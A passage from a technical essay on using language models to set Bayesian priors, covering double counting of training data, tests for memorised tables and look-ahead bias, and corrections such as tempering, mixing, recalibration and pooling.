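Time-limited models let builders test a prior on evidence that came after the training text. With a current model, the training text may often include the data that the system is about to update on. If so, the model's probability already reflects those data, and multiplying it by the likelihood counts them twice.

### How the evidence gets squared

If the model has already learned from the data, a builder who updates on them applies the likelihood ratio a second time:

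correct odds = original odds × likelihood ratio

double-counted odds = original odds × (likelihood ratio)²

Suppose the odds for a theory are 1 to 1000 without the data, and the data favour it by a factor of 100. The correct posterior odds are then 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. A language model that has fully accounted for the data already gives these odds. Someone who mistakes them for prior odds and multiplies by 100 counts the same data twice and gets odds of 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

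The model may have absorbed only part of the evidence. The table measures that part in bits, which are logarithmic, so half of a factor of 100 is a factor of 10.

| Evidence already in the model's odds | Model's odds | Odds after a full update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1000 | 1 to 10 |
| Half | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 |

Only the first row ends at the correct odds. The error can be larger than in the last row if many texts repeat the study and the model treats them as separate evidence.

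When the prior is for a quantity, double counting mainly makes the answer too precise. Suppose a model's prior for a drug's effect comes entirely from a trial of 300 patients. Updating on the same trial leaves the estimate unchanged but divides its standard error by √2, as if the trial had 600 patients. An interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time then contains it about 83% of the time.

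### The data, reports of the result, and related studies

A language model's training text may contain a given dataset, papers that report its result, or only related studies. Updating the model's probability for a theory on that dataset is illegitimate if the result has already influenced the probability.

If a model was trained on papers that report a dataset's result, updating its probability on that dataset normally counts the evidence twice, because the papers state what the data imply. The same is true if it was trained on a review that includes the dataset in its average, even if the review never describes the dataset separately. A current model has almost certainly learned the outcome of the 1993 ulcer trial from reviews and textbooks, so its probability for the bacterial theory can't be used as a prior for an update on that trial.

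Related studies don't rule out an update. A model trained on text up to 1990 could have learned from Marshall and Warren's 1984 report, and a builder could still update it on the 1993 trial. Bayes' rule allows this as long as the likelihood takes the earlier studies into account:

P(theory | earlier studies, data) ∝ P(theory | earlier studies) × P(data | theory, earlier studies)

The last term depends on the earlier studies if they share a weakness with the new data. For example, if two trials used the same faulty test for the bacterium, the second provides less evidence than it would alone.

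A raw table that nobody has analysed in print is harder to judge. Updating on it is illegitimate if the model has learned the relationship between its columns that the theory is about. A model could learn that relationship without being able to reproduce the table's rows, and vice versa.

### Priors for heart disease and concrete

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model for priors on two public datasets. One relates coronary artery disease to six variables, such as age, sex and cholesterol, and the other relates the strength of concrete to its age and seven ingredients. They asked for a normal distribution for each regression coefficient, which measures how strongly a variable affects the outcome. Each model had to propose a moderately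 informative set of priors and a weaker set, justify every number, and state its confidence in each set.

In the moderately informative sets, all three models got every direction right. For example, they expected men to have a higher risk of heart disease and extra water to weaken concrete. The sizes of the effects were less accurate, and many of the priors were too narrow. To measure this, Riegler and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prior p and the distribution q of the estimate from the data alone:

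divergence = ∫ q(θ) log(q(θ) / p(θ)) dθ

Here θ is the coefficient. The divergence is very large if the prior is narrow and in the wrong place, and moderately large if the prior is much too wide. The table gives the averages over the variables, and lower is better.

| Set of priors | Heart disease | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, moderate | 2.15 | 1.67 |
| Claude, weak | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Gemini, moderate | 4.04 | 1.09 |
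| Gemini, weak | 1.55 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT, moderate | 2.38 | 22.50 |
| ChatGPT, weak | 4.19 | 3.73 |

For heart disease, each model put 60–65% of its confidence in its moderate set, but for Claude and Gemini the weak set fitted the data better. Gemini's 4.04 comes mostly from one variable, sex, which has a divergence of 18. A prior as narrow as the data's own estimate would score 18 if its centre were six standard errors from that estimate. For concrete, the moderate sets from Claude and Gemini did well, while ChatGPT's was far too confident. The weak sets from ChatGPT and Gemini centred the priors on zero, which discarded the directions the models had got right.

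None of the priors improved predictions significantly over ordinary regression. Riegler and colleagues had expected this, because both datasets are large enough to outweigh the prior.

The study didn't test whether the models had seen the datasets in training, and its measure can't distinguish a well-informed prior from one derived from those same datasets. A model that copied its priors from a published regression on the same data would have scored almost perfectly.

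### Testing for memorised tables

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests of whether a model has memorised a table:

- Header test: given the table's first rows, the model has to continue with the next ones.
- Row completion: given consecutive rows from a random place, it has to supply the next row.
- Feature completion: given a row with one nearly unique value missing, it has to fill in that value.
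- First token: given consecutive rows, it has to supply only the first token of the next row, which the researchers compare with guessing the most common token.

If a model reproduces rows of a dataset when prompted, that is strong evidence that it memorised them, because it couldn't guess a long series of random measurements. The model may also have memorised rows that the prompt doesn't lead it to reproduce, so failing the test is only weak evidence against memorisation.

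GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue the opening rows of all six well-known tables in the study. For four of them, the other tests also found signs of memorisation. Neither model showed signs of having memorised random rows of a table of Californian housing. Yet when GPT-3.5 was given only that table's name, its column names and examples from other tables, it generated new rows with the same correlations as the original. Some of those correlations may be general knowledge about California, but the result suggests that a model can learn the relationships in a table without memorising its rows.

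Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, also found tests of exact recall too insensitive. They used multiple-choice questions instead, asking which values complete a row or which of five rows is real, and found contamination in four of eight public tables. However, they counted any score significantly above random guessing as contamination, and a model might reach such a score just by picking plausible values. They consider the evidence stronger when a model also beats a program that uses how common each value is.

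### AutoElicit and its private dataset

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) used language models to set priors for medical prediction and checked for leakage. The method prompts a model with 100 wordings of the same prediction task. For each wording, the model gives a mean and standard deviation for every coefficient, and the prior is a weighted mixture of the 100 answers. The prompts include the variable names but none of the data.

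The researchers applied two of Bordt and colleagues' tests to GPT-3.5-turbo. They scored its text by dividing the number of characters that would have to change by the length, so an exact match scores 0.

| Dataset | Opening rows | Random rows |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Breast cancer | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Diabetes | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Hypothyroid | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Capstick and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the opening rows of two tables but not the rest. They add that memorised rows are unlikely to affect a prior when the prompt asks only about coefficients. Their heart disease results support this, because GPT-3.5-turbo's priors for that table were no better than uninformative ones though it had memorised the opening rows perfectly. But neither test can detect whether a model has read papers that report the coefficients.

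The stronger check used data that no model could have seen. One dataset was synthetic, and another was a private set of 371 days of sensor readings from 78 people with dementia, labelled by whether the person had a urinary tract infection. Capstick and colleagues tested three models, and on the private data the priors from all three beat an uninformative prior at every amount of training data. They estimate that this would have saved more than six months of collecting labels. A model could still have learned the findings without seeing the data, because in 2024 the team published an article on detecting these infections. The models date from about the same time, so they may not have learned from it.

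Comparing results on public and private data can also reveal leakage. In an earlier method by Gouk and Gao, a language model invents patients, who are added to the real data. The method did surprisingly well for two pairings of a model with a public dataset, including GPT-4-turbo on heart disease, but it did worse than an uninformative prior on both the private and the synthetic data. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the models were reproducing real patients from the public datasets.

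### Whether the heart disease and concrete data had leaked

The models used by Riegler and colleagues had very probably seen the heart disease table. Both research teams took it from the University of California, Irvine's public archive, and 46% of the patients have the disease in both versions. GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced its opening rows exactly, and newer models have presumably trained on similar web text. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could also supply the column names and realistic rows of a heart disease table, though perhaps from another version. The models could also have learned the results from the many published papers that analyse the data.

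The concrete table comes from the same archive. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes the public tables used in five earlier studies, many of them from this archive, as "almost certainly" in training text. Language models have therefore probably been trained on the concrete data, but none of the memorisation tests described here included that table.

Even so, the heart disease priors don't look copied. All three models' priors gave age a much stronger effect than it has in this dataset, and priors copied from the published regression would have been closer. The models' justifications cited large related population studies, such as the Framingham Heart Study. These explanations don't prove where the numbers came from, but they are consistent with the mismatch. The directions of the effects most likely came from general medical knowledge, and any double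 counting was probably slight.

### Look-ahead bias

The same problem, called look-ahead bias, arises when researchers ask a model to predict an event that its training text describes. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for it with outcomes that nobody could have predicted. They gave a model records of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked about risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. In another test, a model picked the winner in 70–80% of US House elections decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%, though forecasters generally treat such results as unpredictable.

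These tests can prove leakage but can't rule it out, because an answer can reflect later events without naming them. The model's answer about the video-conferencing company Zoom mentioned competition as more companies "shift to remote work". That was reasonable to write in 2019, but far more likely from someone who knew about the events of 2020.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a test that a builder can adapt. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked whether its share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure of recall is

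recall = P("up") + P("down")

The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares soared after the company announced a government loan. Average recall fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended. When the model did receive a headline, its forecasts were more strongly related to actual returns on the days with high recall. This link disappeared for 2024, which was also after the training data ended.

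A builder can check whether a study's result was in the model's training data by giving the model the study's title and date and asking for the result. Scientific results are easier to predict than share prices, so a correct answer about the direction of an effect may come from general knowledge. It is safer to ask for the number of patients or the exact recurrence rate. The builder can compare these answers with the model's answers about studies published after its training cut-off, where any confident answer is a guess.

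### Why telling a model to forget is unreliable

Telling a model in the prompt to ignore a study doesn't undo the changes that training on the study made to its parameters. The study's data have also affected the model's probabilities for many other claims, and the model has no record of which changes came from which study. It can avoid mentioning a result and still give a probability that the result has influenced.

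Sarkar and Vafa found that telling a model not to use future information didn't eliminate the leakage. Gao and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu that models often recalled past economic figures almost exactly, even when instructed to respect a historical date. An instruction could also make a model overcorrect and give a theory less probability than it had before the data existed. Without a model that never saw the data for comparison, a builder can't tell whether the data is still leaking or the model has overcorrected.

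### Remedies and their limits

The cleanest remedy is to **use data newer than the cut-off**, which suits a system that runs its own experiments. Bordt and colleagues show how much the cut-off matters. When GPT-4 forecast the next day's value of the NASDAQ share index, its typical error was 0.07% for 2020 but 1.30% for 2022, slightly worse than repeating the previous day's value. But this remedy leaves little data, and published cut-off dates aren't always accurate. Conference abstracts and press releases may also reveal a result before the paper appears. A builder who adds articles to the prompt, as suggested earlier for rare subjects, has to leave out any that report the data under study.

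**A builder can use a time-limited model.** Besides the historical models described earlier, Luo and colleagues mention families with yearly cut-offs from 2000 to 2024, so a builder could pair a 2015 dataset with a 2014 model. These models have at most 4 billion parameters, so they store less knowledge than larger models. In *DatedGPT* (2026), a trading signal from instruction-tuned models earned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when each year's headlines went to a model trained only on earlier text, and 33.0 when they all went to the latest model. About a seventh of the latest model's return may therefore have come from look-ahead, although that model could also be better for other reasons.

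Sarkar and Vafa point out that old text can also leak later knowledge if someone selected it with hindsight. A library that kept the books of successful scientists and discarded the rest would make the successful theories look more popular in their own time than they were.

Renaming variables or slightly altering the data is a good test for memorisation. GPT-4 predicted Titanic passengers' survival with 96% accuracy from the original table, but with only 82% accuracy after Bordt and colleagues changed names, identifiers and irrelevant digits. Such changes made no difference on tables published after the model was trained. Anyone building a prior should at least avoid a dataset's distinctive labels. Riegler and colleagues' prompt included the column names "trestbps" and "thalach", which could cue memorised content from the dataset they come from. "Resting blood pressure" and "maximum heart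 rate" would do instead.

Hiding more than that removes the knowledge that makes the model useful. When Bordt and colleagues replaced all the column names with X1, X2 and so on and rescaled the values, GPT-4's accuracy on a new table of incomes fell from 78% to 57%. Disguising the data can also fail. In Sarkar and Vafa's tests, a model identified 70% of the companies from excerpts of calls with the company's name removed. Renaming also can't remove what the model has learned from published results about heart disease in general.

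**Discount the likelihood.** If a is the share of the evidence, in bits, that the model has already absorbed, the correct update is

posterior odds = model's odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1 − a)

In the example with half the evidence absorbed, the model's odds are 1 to 100. Multiplying them by √100 gives the correct odds of 1 to 10. If the builder assumed that a was zero, the result would be 1 to 1, and if they assumed it was one, the result would be 1 to 100. The builder could work out a from an older model that predates the data. If that model's odds were 1 to 1000, the change to 1 to 100 means that a is one half. But the builder could also multiply the older model's odds by 100 and get 1 to 10 without estimating a. Discounting is therefore mainly useful when no such model exists and the builder can estimate a from similar studies. The builder should then report a range with the result.

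One way to avoid double counting is to treat the model's number as the posterior. If the model has already absorbed all the data, the builder can leave its odds at 1 to 10 and update only on later results. However, nobody can check how much weight the model gave the data. An elicited belief is a better choice here than a string probability, which also reflects how often people repeated the result.

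### The problem of old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a closely related problem in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists regard this as strong evidence for the theory. But Bayes' rule seems to give it no weight. If scientists were already certain of the evidence E, its probability was 1, and its probability given the theory T was also 1, so

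P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T)

Starting with a probability that already includes the evidence causes two problems. Treating the evidence as new counts it twice, while applying Bayes' theorem strictly implies that known evidence can never support a theory.

One reply, which Colin Howson defended, is to use a counterfactual prior. This is the probability the theory would have had for someone who didn't know about Mercury's orbit but knew everything else. In the example at the start of this section, the counterfactual prior odds are 1 to 1000. Model builders face the same question when they ask what probability a model would have assigned to a theory if it hadn't been trained on a particular dataset.

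Glymour objected that the question often has no definite answer. Einstein had used Mercury's orbit to check an earlier version of his theory, so without that evidence he might have developed a different theory. If we imagine physicists who lacked the evidence, it isn't clear which of their other beliefs we should change too.

The question can have a definite answer for a language model because developers can train one without the evidence, but they have to decide what to leave out. If they delete only the report of the 1993 ulcer trial, its conclusion will remain in thousands of reviews and guidelines. Deleting every text the trial influenced would be nearly impossible and would also remove independent studies. Ending the training text in 1992 removes the trial completely, along with all later research.

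Each choice gives a different prior. The date cut-off is the easiest to check, but a posterior for today then requires a likelihood that covers all the relevant evidence since 1992, not only the trial. Whatever the choice, the likelihood should cover exactly the evidence missing from the training text.

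## Correcting the prior before use

When the checks show that a prior is too confident or favours popular theories, a builder can keep the language model and adjust its probabilities. The corrections in this table do this, whereas mutual-information scoring and retrieval change how the model produces the probabilities.

| Correction | Error it addresses | Cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
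| Tempering | Odds that are too extreme | Weakens justified odds along with unjustified ones | Accurate theories lose probability on settled questions |
| Mixing with an even spread | Probabilities close to zero | Raises every bad theory on the list | False theories take the lead after one lucky result |
| Recalibration | Scores that don't match how often claims are true | Needs many settled claims like the open ones | Worse results on settled claims left out of the fit |
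| Pooling models | Errors peculiar to one model | A full set of queries for each model | The pool does no better than its best member |

### Tempering

Tempering raises every probability to the same power t, between 0 and 1, and rescales the results to add up to one:

tempered prior of theory i = pᵢ^t / (p₁^t + p₂^t + …)

Raising the probabilities to the power t also raises the odds between any two theories to the power t. With t = 0.5, odds of 1000 to 1 become about 32 to 1, which halves the lead from about 10 bits to about 5. With t = 1 the odds stay the same, and with t = 0 all the theories become equally probable. A negative t would reverse the ranking. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) discusses negative powers for the word frequencies stored inside language models.

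The method suits errors that multiply every log-odds by the same factor. In the earlier account of tuning, for example, preference training raised the odds between equally good answers to a power γ. Setting t to 1/γ reverses this. With γ = 2, odds of 810,000 to 1 return to the base model's 900 to 1.

Relaxing t towards 1 as data come in may not help much. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) studies a similar exponent, which discounts data from earlier studies, and finds essentially no benefit from changing it as new data arrive. The influence of the old data fades anyway as new observations accumulate.

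### Mixing with an even spread

Mixing sets aside a share ε of the probability and divides it equally among the N theories on the list:

mixed prior of theory i = (1 − ε) × pᵢ + ε / N

With a tenth of the weight spread evenly over ten theories, a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.0109. Unlike tempering, mixing can also raise a listed theory's probability from zero. With these settings, every theory gets at least 1%, so overcoming the prior never takes more than about 6.6 bits of evidence, and mixing never lowers a theory's log probability by more than about 0.15 bits.

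Neither method uses information about which theories are good. Suppose a model gives acid 90%, stress 9.2% and eight other explanations of ulcers 0.1% each (invented numbers). Only one of the eight, the bacterium, is correct.

| | Original | Tempered, t = 0.5 | Mixed, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid | 90% | 63% | 82% |
| Stress | 9.2% | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Bacterium | 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| The seven wrong explanations together | 0.7% | 14.7% | 7.6% |
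| One of the seven, after a misleading result | 1.0% | 17.7% | 9.9% |

The misleading result in the last row favours that explanation over every alternative by a factor of ten. This hardly matters under the original prior, but under the tempered one it makes the false theory a serious candidate. That risk is reasonable for a system that will run more experiments, since they should eliminate the theory, but less so for a system that has to act on its predictions immediately.

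For a numerical quantity, such as a drug's effect, the equivalent is to mix the model's prior with a much wider one. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the formula for the wide prior's share after the data arrive:

new share = ε × W / (ε × W + (1 − ε) × M)

W is the probability of the data under the wide prior, and M is their probability under the model's prior. If ε is 0.1 and the data are 100 times as probable under the wide prior, its weight rises from 10% to 92%, so the model's prior has little influence on the result. But the wide prior can be too wide. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) explains that if ε stays fixed while the width grows without limit, W shrinks towards zero. The weight on the model's prior then approaches 100%, even when the data contradict it.

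*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) tested this kind of mixture on regression coefficients. With 20 observations from each of 18 outside datasets, a language model's prior clearly beat the best standard prior on six datasets and was at least 8.8% worse on four. A rule that either accepted or rejected the model's prior outright had an error up to 13.9% above that of the best choice in hindsight, compared with at most 7.5% for the mixture.

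### Recalibration

Recalibration learns the correction from claims whose truth is now known. The commonest version, Platt scaling, fits two numbers:

corrected log-odds = a × model's log-odds + b

For a single claim, setting b to zero gives tempering with t = a. Changing b raises or lowers the probabilities of all the claims together, which helps if the model gives "true" too much probability. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also fits a separate offset for each source of questions, because a model can be overconfident on one source and underconfident on another.

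In an earlier example, popular theories led their rivals by 7 bits on average when they were true and by 3 bits when they were false, with a standard deviation of 4 bits. If popular theories are right half the time, then a = 0.36 and b = −1.8 bits. The correction reduces acid's odds from 900 to 1 (9.8 bits) to about 3.3 to 1 (1.7 bits).

A correction parameter fitted on other forecasts can make probabilities less accurate and less consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used a = √3, a value taken from earlier work where it made underconfident forecasts more extreme. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, got 1.7% worse, and inconsistency between the probabilities of claims and their negations rose by 61%.

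Platt scaling with a positive slope *a* also can't change which claims a model ranks highest. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug raises a gene's activity in a given line of cancer cells. The models read the results of 2 to 16 related experiments and then gave a probability. Claude Opus 5 rated a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a false one 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 74%. Yet their Brier scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Rescaling fixed most of that problem without changing the ranking. Training a smaller model to minimise the error of its probabilities improved both the probabilities and the ranking, and one version rated the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time.

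### The Logit-based Calibrated Prior

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, apply recalibration to correlations. A correlation measures how closely two variables move together, from −1 to 1. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads descriptions of two variables and predicts their correlation.
2. A program reads the probabilities of the alternative tokens at each position of the answer, lists the numbers they could form, and adds up different spellings of the same number, such as "0.65" and ".65".
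3. It replaces each number rⱼ, which has probability pⱼ, with a bell curve of width σ, and adds the curves together:

density at r ∝ Σⱼ pⱼ × exp(−(r − rⱼ)² / (2σ²))

Gong and Castro Fernandez calibrated the prior by setting σ to 0.4, the value that gave 300 known correlations the highest average probability density. They then tested the prior on 2,096 other pairs of variables from public datasets. The last column of the table shows the average negative natural logarithm of the density at the observed correlation, so lower is better.

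| Prior | 95% intervals that contained the observed value | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 92.3% | 0.69 |
| Normal curve with mean and width stated by GPT-4o | 49.1% | 4.10 |
| Token probabilities, width from a standard rule | 59.9% | 1.73 |
| Logit-based Calibrated Prior | 89.2% | 0.27 |

The third and fourth rows start from the same token probabilities, and both got the direction of the correlation right 78.8% of the time. The probabilities scored much worse than the uniform prior before calibration, but beat it afterward by 0.42, or 0.6 bits per correlation, which is a real but small gain. The calibrated prior also outperformed RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained on a fifth of the benchmark, at classifying pairs as strongly correlated or not.

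GPT-4o's own statements of uncertainty were nearly useless. It gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of the pairs, and for 46 of 50 pairs whose names were random strings. Its explanation, when asked, was that the figure assumed a sample of 100, for which 0.1 would be about right if there were no correlation. The figure therefore reflected the sampling noise in a typical study and left out the model's own uncertainty about the correlation.

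To test for memorisation, the researchers had another model write new contexts that would plausibly reverse 84 correlations GPT-4o had got right. GPT-4o's prior changed to match the new context in 80 cases. This shows that it can use a description, but the contexts were invented and there are no data on them.

### Whether a fit carries over to open questions

Gong and Castro Fernandez argue that σ can stay at 0.4 as long as the model, the prompt and the task stay the same. That assumes new questions are about as hard as the old ones. Their test pairs came from the same kinds of public tables as everyday statistics, and they kept only statistically significant correlations. A correlation that nobody has studied may be much harder to predict, and would then need a wider prior.

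Igoe and colleagues tested transfer by training a model on two areas of biology and testing it on a third. It kept between 26% and 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score. The probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but the model lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones.

Even the calibration that did transfer may not hold outside the benchmark. Igoe and colleagues made half the hypotheses true in every area, and they suggest this may be why the calibration transferred. The original data recorded which genes cancer cells depend on, and only 9.7% of the gene and cell pairs were positive. A correction fitted to the balanced set would overstate the odds in the original data by a factor of 9.3, or 3.2 bits. A builder who knows the true rate can fix this by subtracting 3.2 bits from b, but for open theories the rate is usually a guess.

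*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on models that grade other models' answers, gives conditions under which reweighting old cases can adapt a correction fitted on them to new cases. Similar cases must be equally likely to be true in both sets, and every new case must resemble some of the old ones. Settled science probably fails the first condition, because people wrote much of the text about it after the disputes had ended. A correction fitted on settled questions would therefore give the model's probabilities too much weight.

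Questions settled after the model's training cut-off are a better basis for fitting the correction. The builder should also hold back whole questions when testing the correction. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that its calibration results may be optimistic, because the data used for fitting could include other forecasts on the question being tested.

No work from 2025 or 2026 found for this topic tested such a correction on rival explanatory theories like acid and the bacterium. Igoe and colleagues used the closest hypotheses, but each concerns a single measurement, and the models saw evidence first, so the study tested posteriors rather than priors. Cheng and colleagues applied their method for inferring a model's standing preferences to a benchmark of social bias. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) recalibrated priors for numerical quantities. Zou and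 Liu report that before recalibration, the models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time.

### Pooling models

Averaging several models' log-odds cancels errors that differ from model to model, but not errors they share. Suppose text that every model has read causes a shared error with a standard deviation of 3 bits, and each model adds an error of its own with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The correlation between two models' errors is then

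3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

A single model's typical error is 3.2 bits. Averaging five models lowers it only to 3.0 bits, whereas averaging five models with independent errors of the same size would lower it to 1.4 bits. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same split between shared and individual errors to choose which models to combine.

Multiplying the models' odds is far more dangerous than averaging them. If five models have all learned from 500 copies of one study naming acid as the cause, each may give odds of 100 to 1 for acid. Multiplying them gives ten billion to 1, as if each model had learned from separate evidence. Zou and Liu prove the equivalent for numerical priors, showing that when the errors share a bias, each added model makes the combined prior more certain but leaves it wrong.

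Several studies have measured how similar the errors are:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The more accurate the models, the more their errors agreed, even across companies.
- On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
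- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60–0.69 after allowing for extreme values, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.
- Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92–0.99 between repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and models from different companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one.

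The last figure partly reflects a misreading that the models shared. They tended to give each variable's effect on its own, while the scoring used its effect with the other variables held fixed. On one dataset, removing the component due to this misreading lowered the correlations between models to 0.09–0.78.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so the models' errors on a question all include the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have errors with a correlation of about 0.86.

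None of these tasks involved choosing between theories, but the shared errors probably include a preference for popular answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found that preference in every model family it tested. Pooling is therefore a poor way to correct for it, though pooling can still reduce the effect of a single model's quirks.

Agreement between paraphrases has the same weakness. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the spread of a model's answers across paraphrases as the width of its prior. If the paraphrases' errors have a correlation of 0.95, that spread is only about a fifth of the typical error, so the prior will be much too narrow.

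### Sensitivity reporting

Since no correction is certain to be right, the builder should calculate the posterior under several priors and report how much evidence would reverse the ranking. That amount equals the leading theory's prior lead, measured in bits. The table does this for the ulcer example, with acid and the bacterium as the only two theories. Each experiment favours the bacterium by a factor of ten.

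| Prior | Odds, acid to bacterium | Evidence that cancels acid's lead | Bacterium after two experiments | Bacterium after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 to 1 | 9.8 bits | 10% | 92% |
| Mixed, ε = 0.1 | 75 to 1 | 6.2 bits | 57% | 99.3% |
| Tempered, t = 0.5 | 30 to 1 | 4.9 bits | 77% | 99.7% |
| Recalibrated | 3.3 to 1 | 1.7 bits | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Even | 1 to 1 | 0 bits | 99% | over 99.9% |

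After two experiments, which supply 6.6 bits of evidence, acid still leads under the original prior, but the bacterium leads under all the others. Anyone reporting this result should say that the conclusion depends on the prior, and that with another 3.2 bits, or about one more experiment, the ranking would be the same under every prior.

The first four priors all come from the same model and could share a mistake, so it is worth including the even prior too. A prior from a specialist who doubts the leading theory is also useful. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for clinical trials, produces reports of this kind. In its example, the interim data did not conflict with the experts' combined prior or with a mixed version of it, but conflicted mildly with a deliberately sceptical prior.

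The builder should commit to a list of priors before looking at the data. Otherwise, after two experiments, someone could choose among the five priors to report a probability for the bacterium as low as 10% or as high as 99%, and cite a formula to justify it.

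## Replacing the text-based prior

Every correction so far starts from a language model's probabilities. A builder can instead set the prior by a rule that doesn't depend on how often people write about each theory.

### Description length

One such rule is the description-length prior that Bengio and colleagues (2025) use, which halves a theory's prior for each extra bit:

prior of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits)

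A long theory therefore has to fit the data much better than a short one to compete with it.

Suppose a newly discovered force weakens with distance, and two theories describe how. One divides a constant k by the distance, and the other divides it by the distance squared. A language with 16 symbols uses 4 bits for each. If it has a symbol r for distance, the first theory is "k/r" (12 bits) and the second is "k/r/r" (20 bits). If it has a symbol q for squared distance instead, the first theory becomes "k/√q" (16 bits) and the second "k/q" (12 bits). The last row of the table gives invented surprisals for a language model, which would probably favour the inverse-square law because textbooks describe gravity and electric forces that way.

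| Source of the prior | Inverse distance | Inverse square | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with a symbol for distance | 12 bits | 20 bits | 256 to 1 for inverse distance |
| Length, with a symbol for squared distance | 16 bits | 12 bits | 16 to 1 for inverse square |
| Language model | 18 bits | 12 bits | 64 to 1 for inverse square |

The choice of symbols reverses the ranking. The length of a theory's shortest description can differ between two general-purpose programming languages by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But such a program can be hundreds of bits long, and many datasets don't contain enough evidence to outweigh a difference that large.

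A text's surprisal is also a measure of its length, because a compression program built on a language model needs about that many bits to store the text. A prior based on string probability is therefore a description-length prior in a language with short codes for familiar phrases. Replacing it means choosing a language that people's writing habits didn't shape. This is hard to do completely, because scientific notation uses its shortest symbols for the quantities that appear in accepted theories.

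A length rule also discards knowledge. The language model favors the inverse-square law partly because the law is popular and partly because of a sensible generalization from other forces, and the rule excludes both influences.

### Letting the model propose and a rule weigh

A hybrid uses the language model to generate candidate theories and a separate rule to weigh them, as several systems described earlier do. Bengio and colleagues (2025) think language models may be suited to generating theories because people write a great deal about causes and explanations. They compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every mountain without visiting every spot. As a partial remedy, they suggest including every theory that scientists have already proposed. The bacterial theory of ulcers would then be on the list even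 if the model almost never generated it.

The language model can still influence the weights if it also translates the theories into code. Forty unnecessary bits in a program divide its prior by about a trillion, so the builder has to look for the shortest program for each theory before comparing them.

Theories that take a lot of computation to apply are also at a disadvantage. A detailed theory may give high probability to only a few outcomes, and a system with limited computing power may fail to work out which ones. It then underestimates the probability of the data under that theory. Bengio and colleagues consider this useful because it explains why chemists rely on approximate theories for large molecules when the equations of quantum physics are too hard to solve. But for a builder who wants to know which theory is true, it adds an unintended penalty on theories that are hard to compute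 with.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep a theory's popularity out of the prior while still using the knowledge in the literature. The prior is over possible accounts of the world, and the fact that people wrote certain things is part of the evidence that those accounts have to explain. The design comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, and has four main parts.

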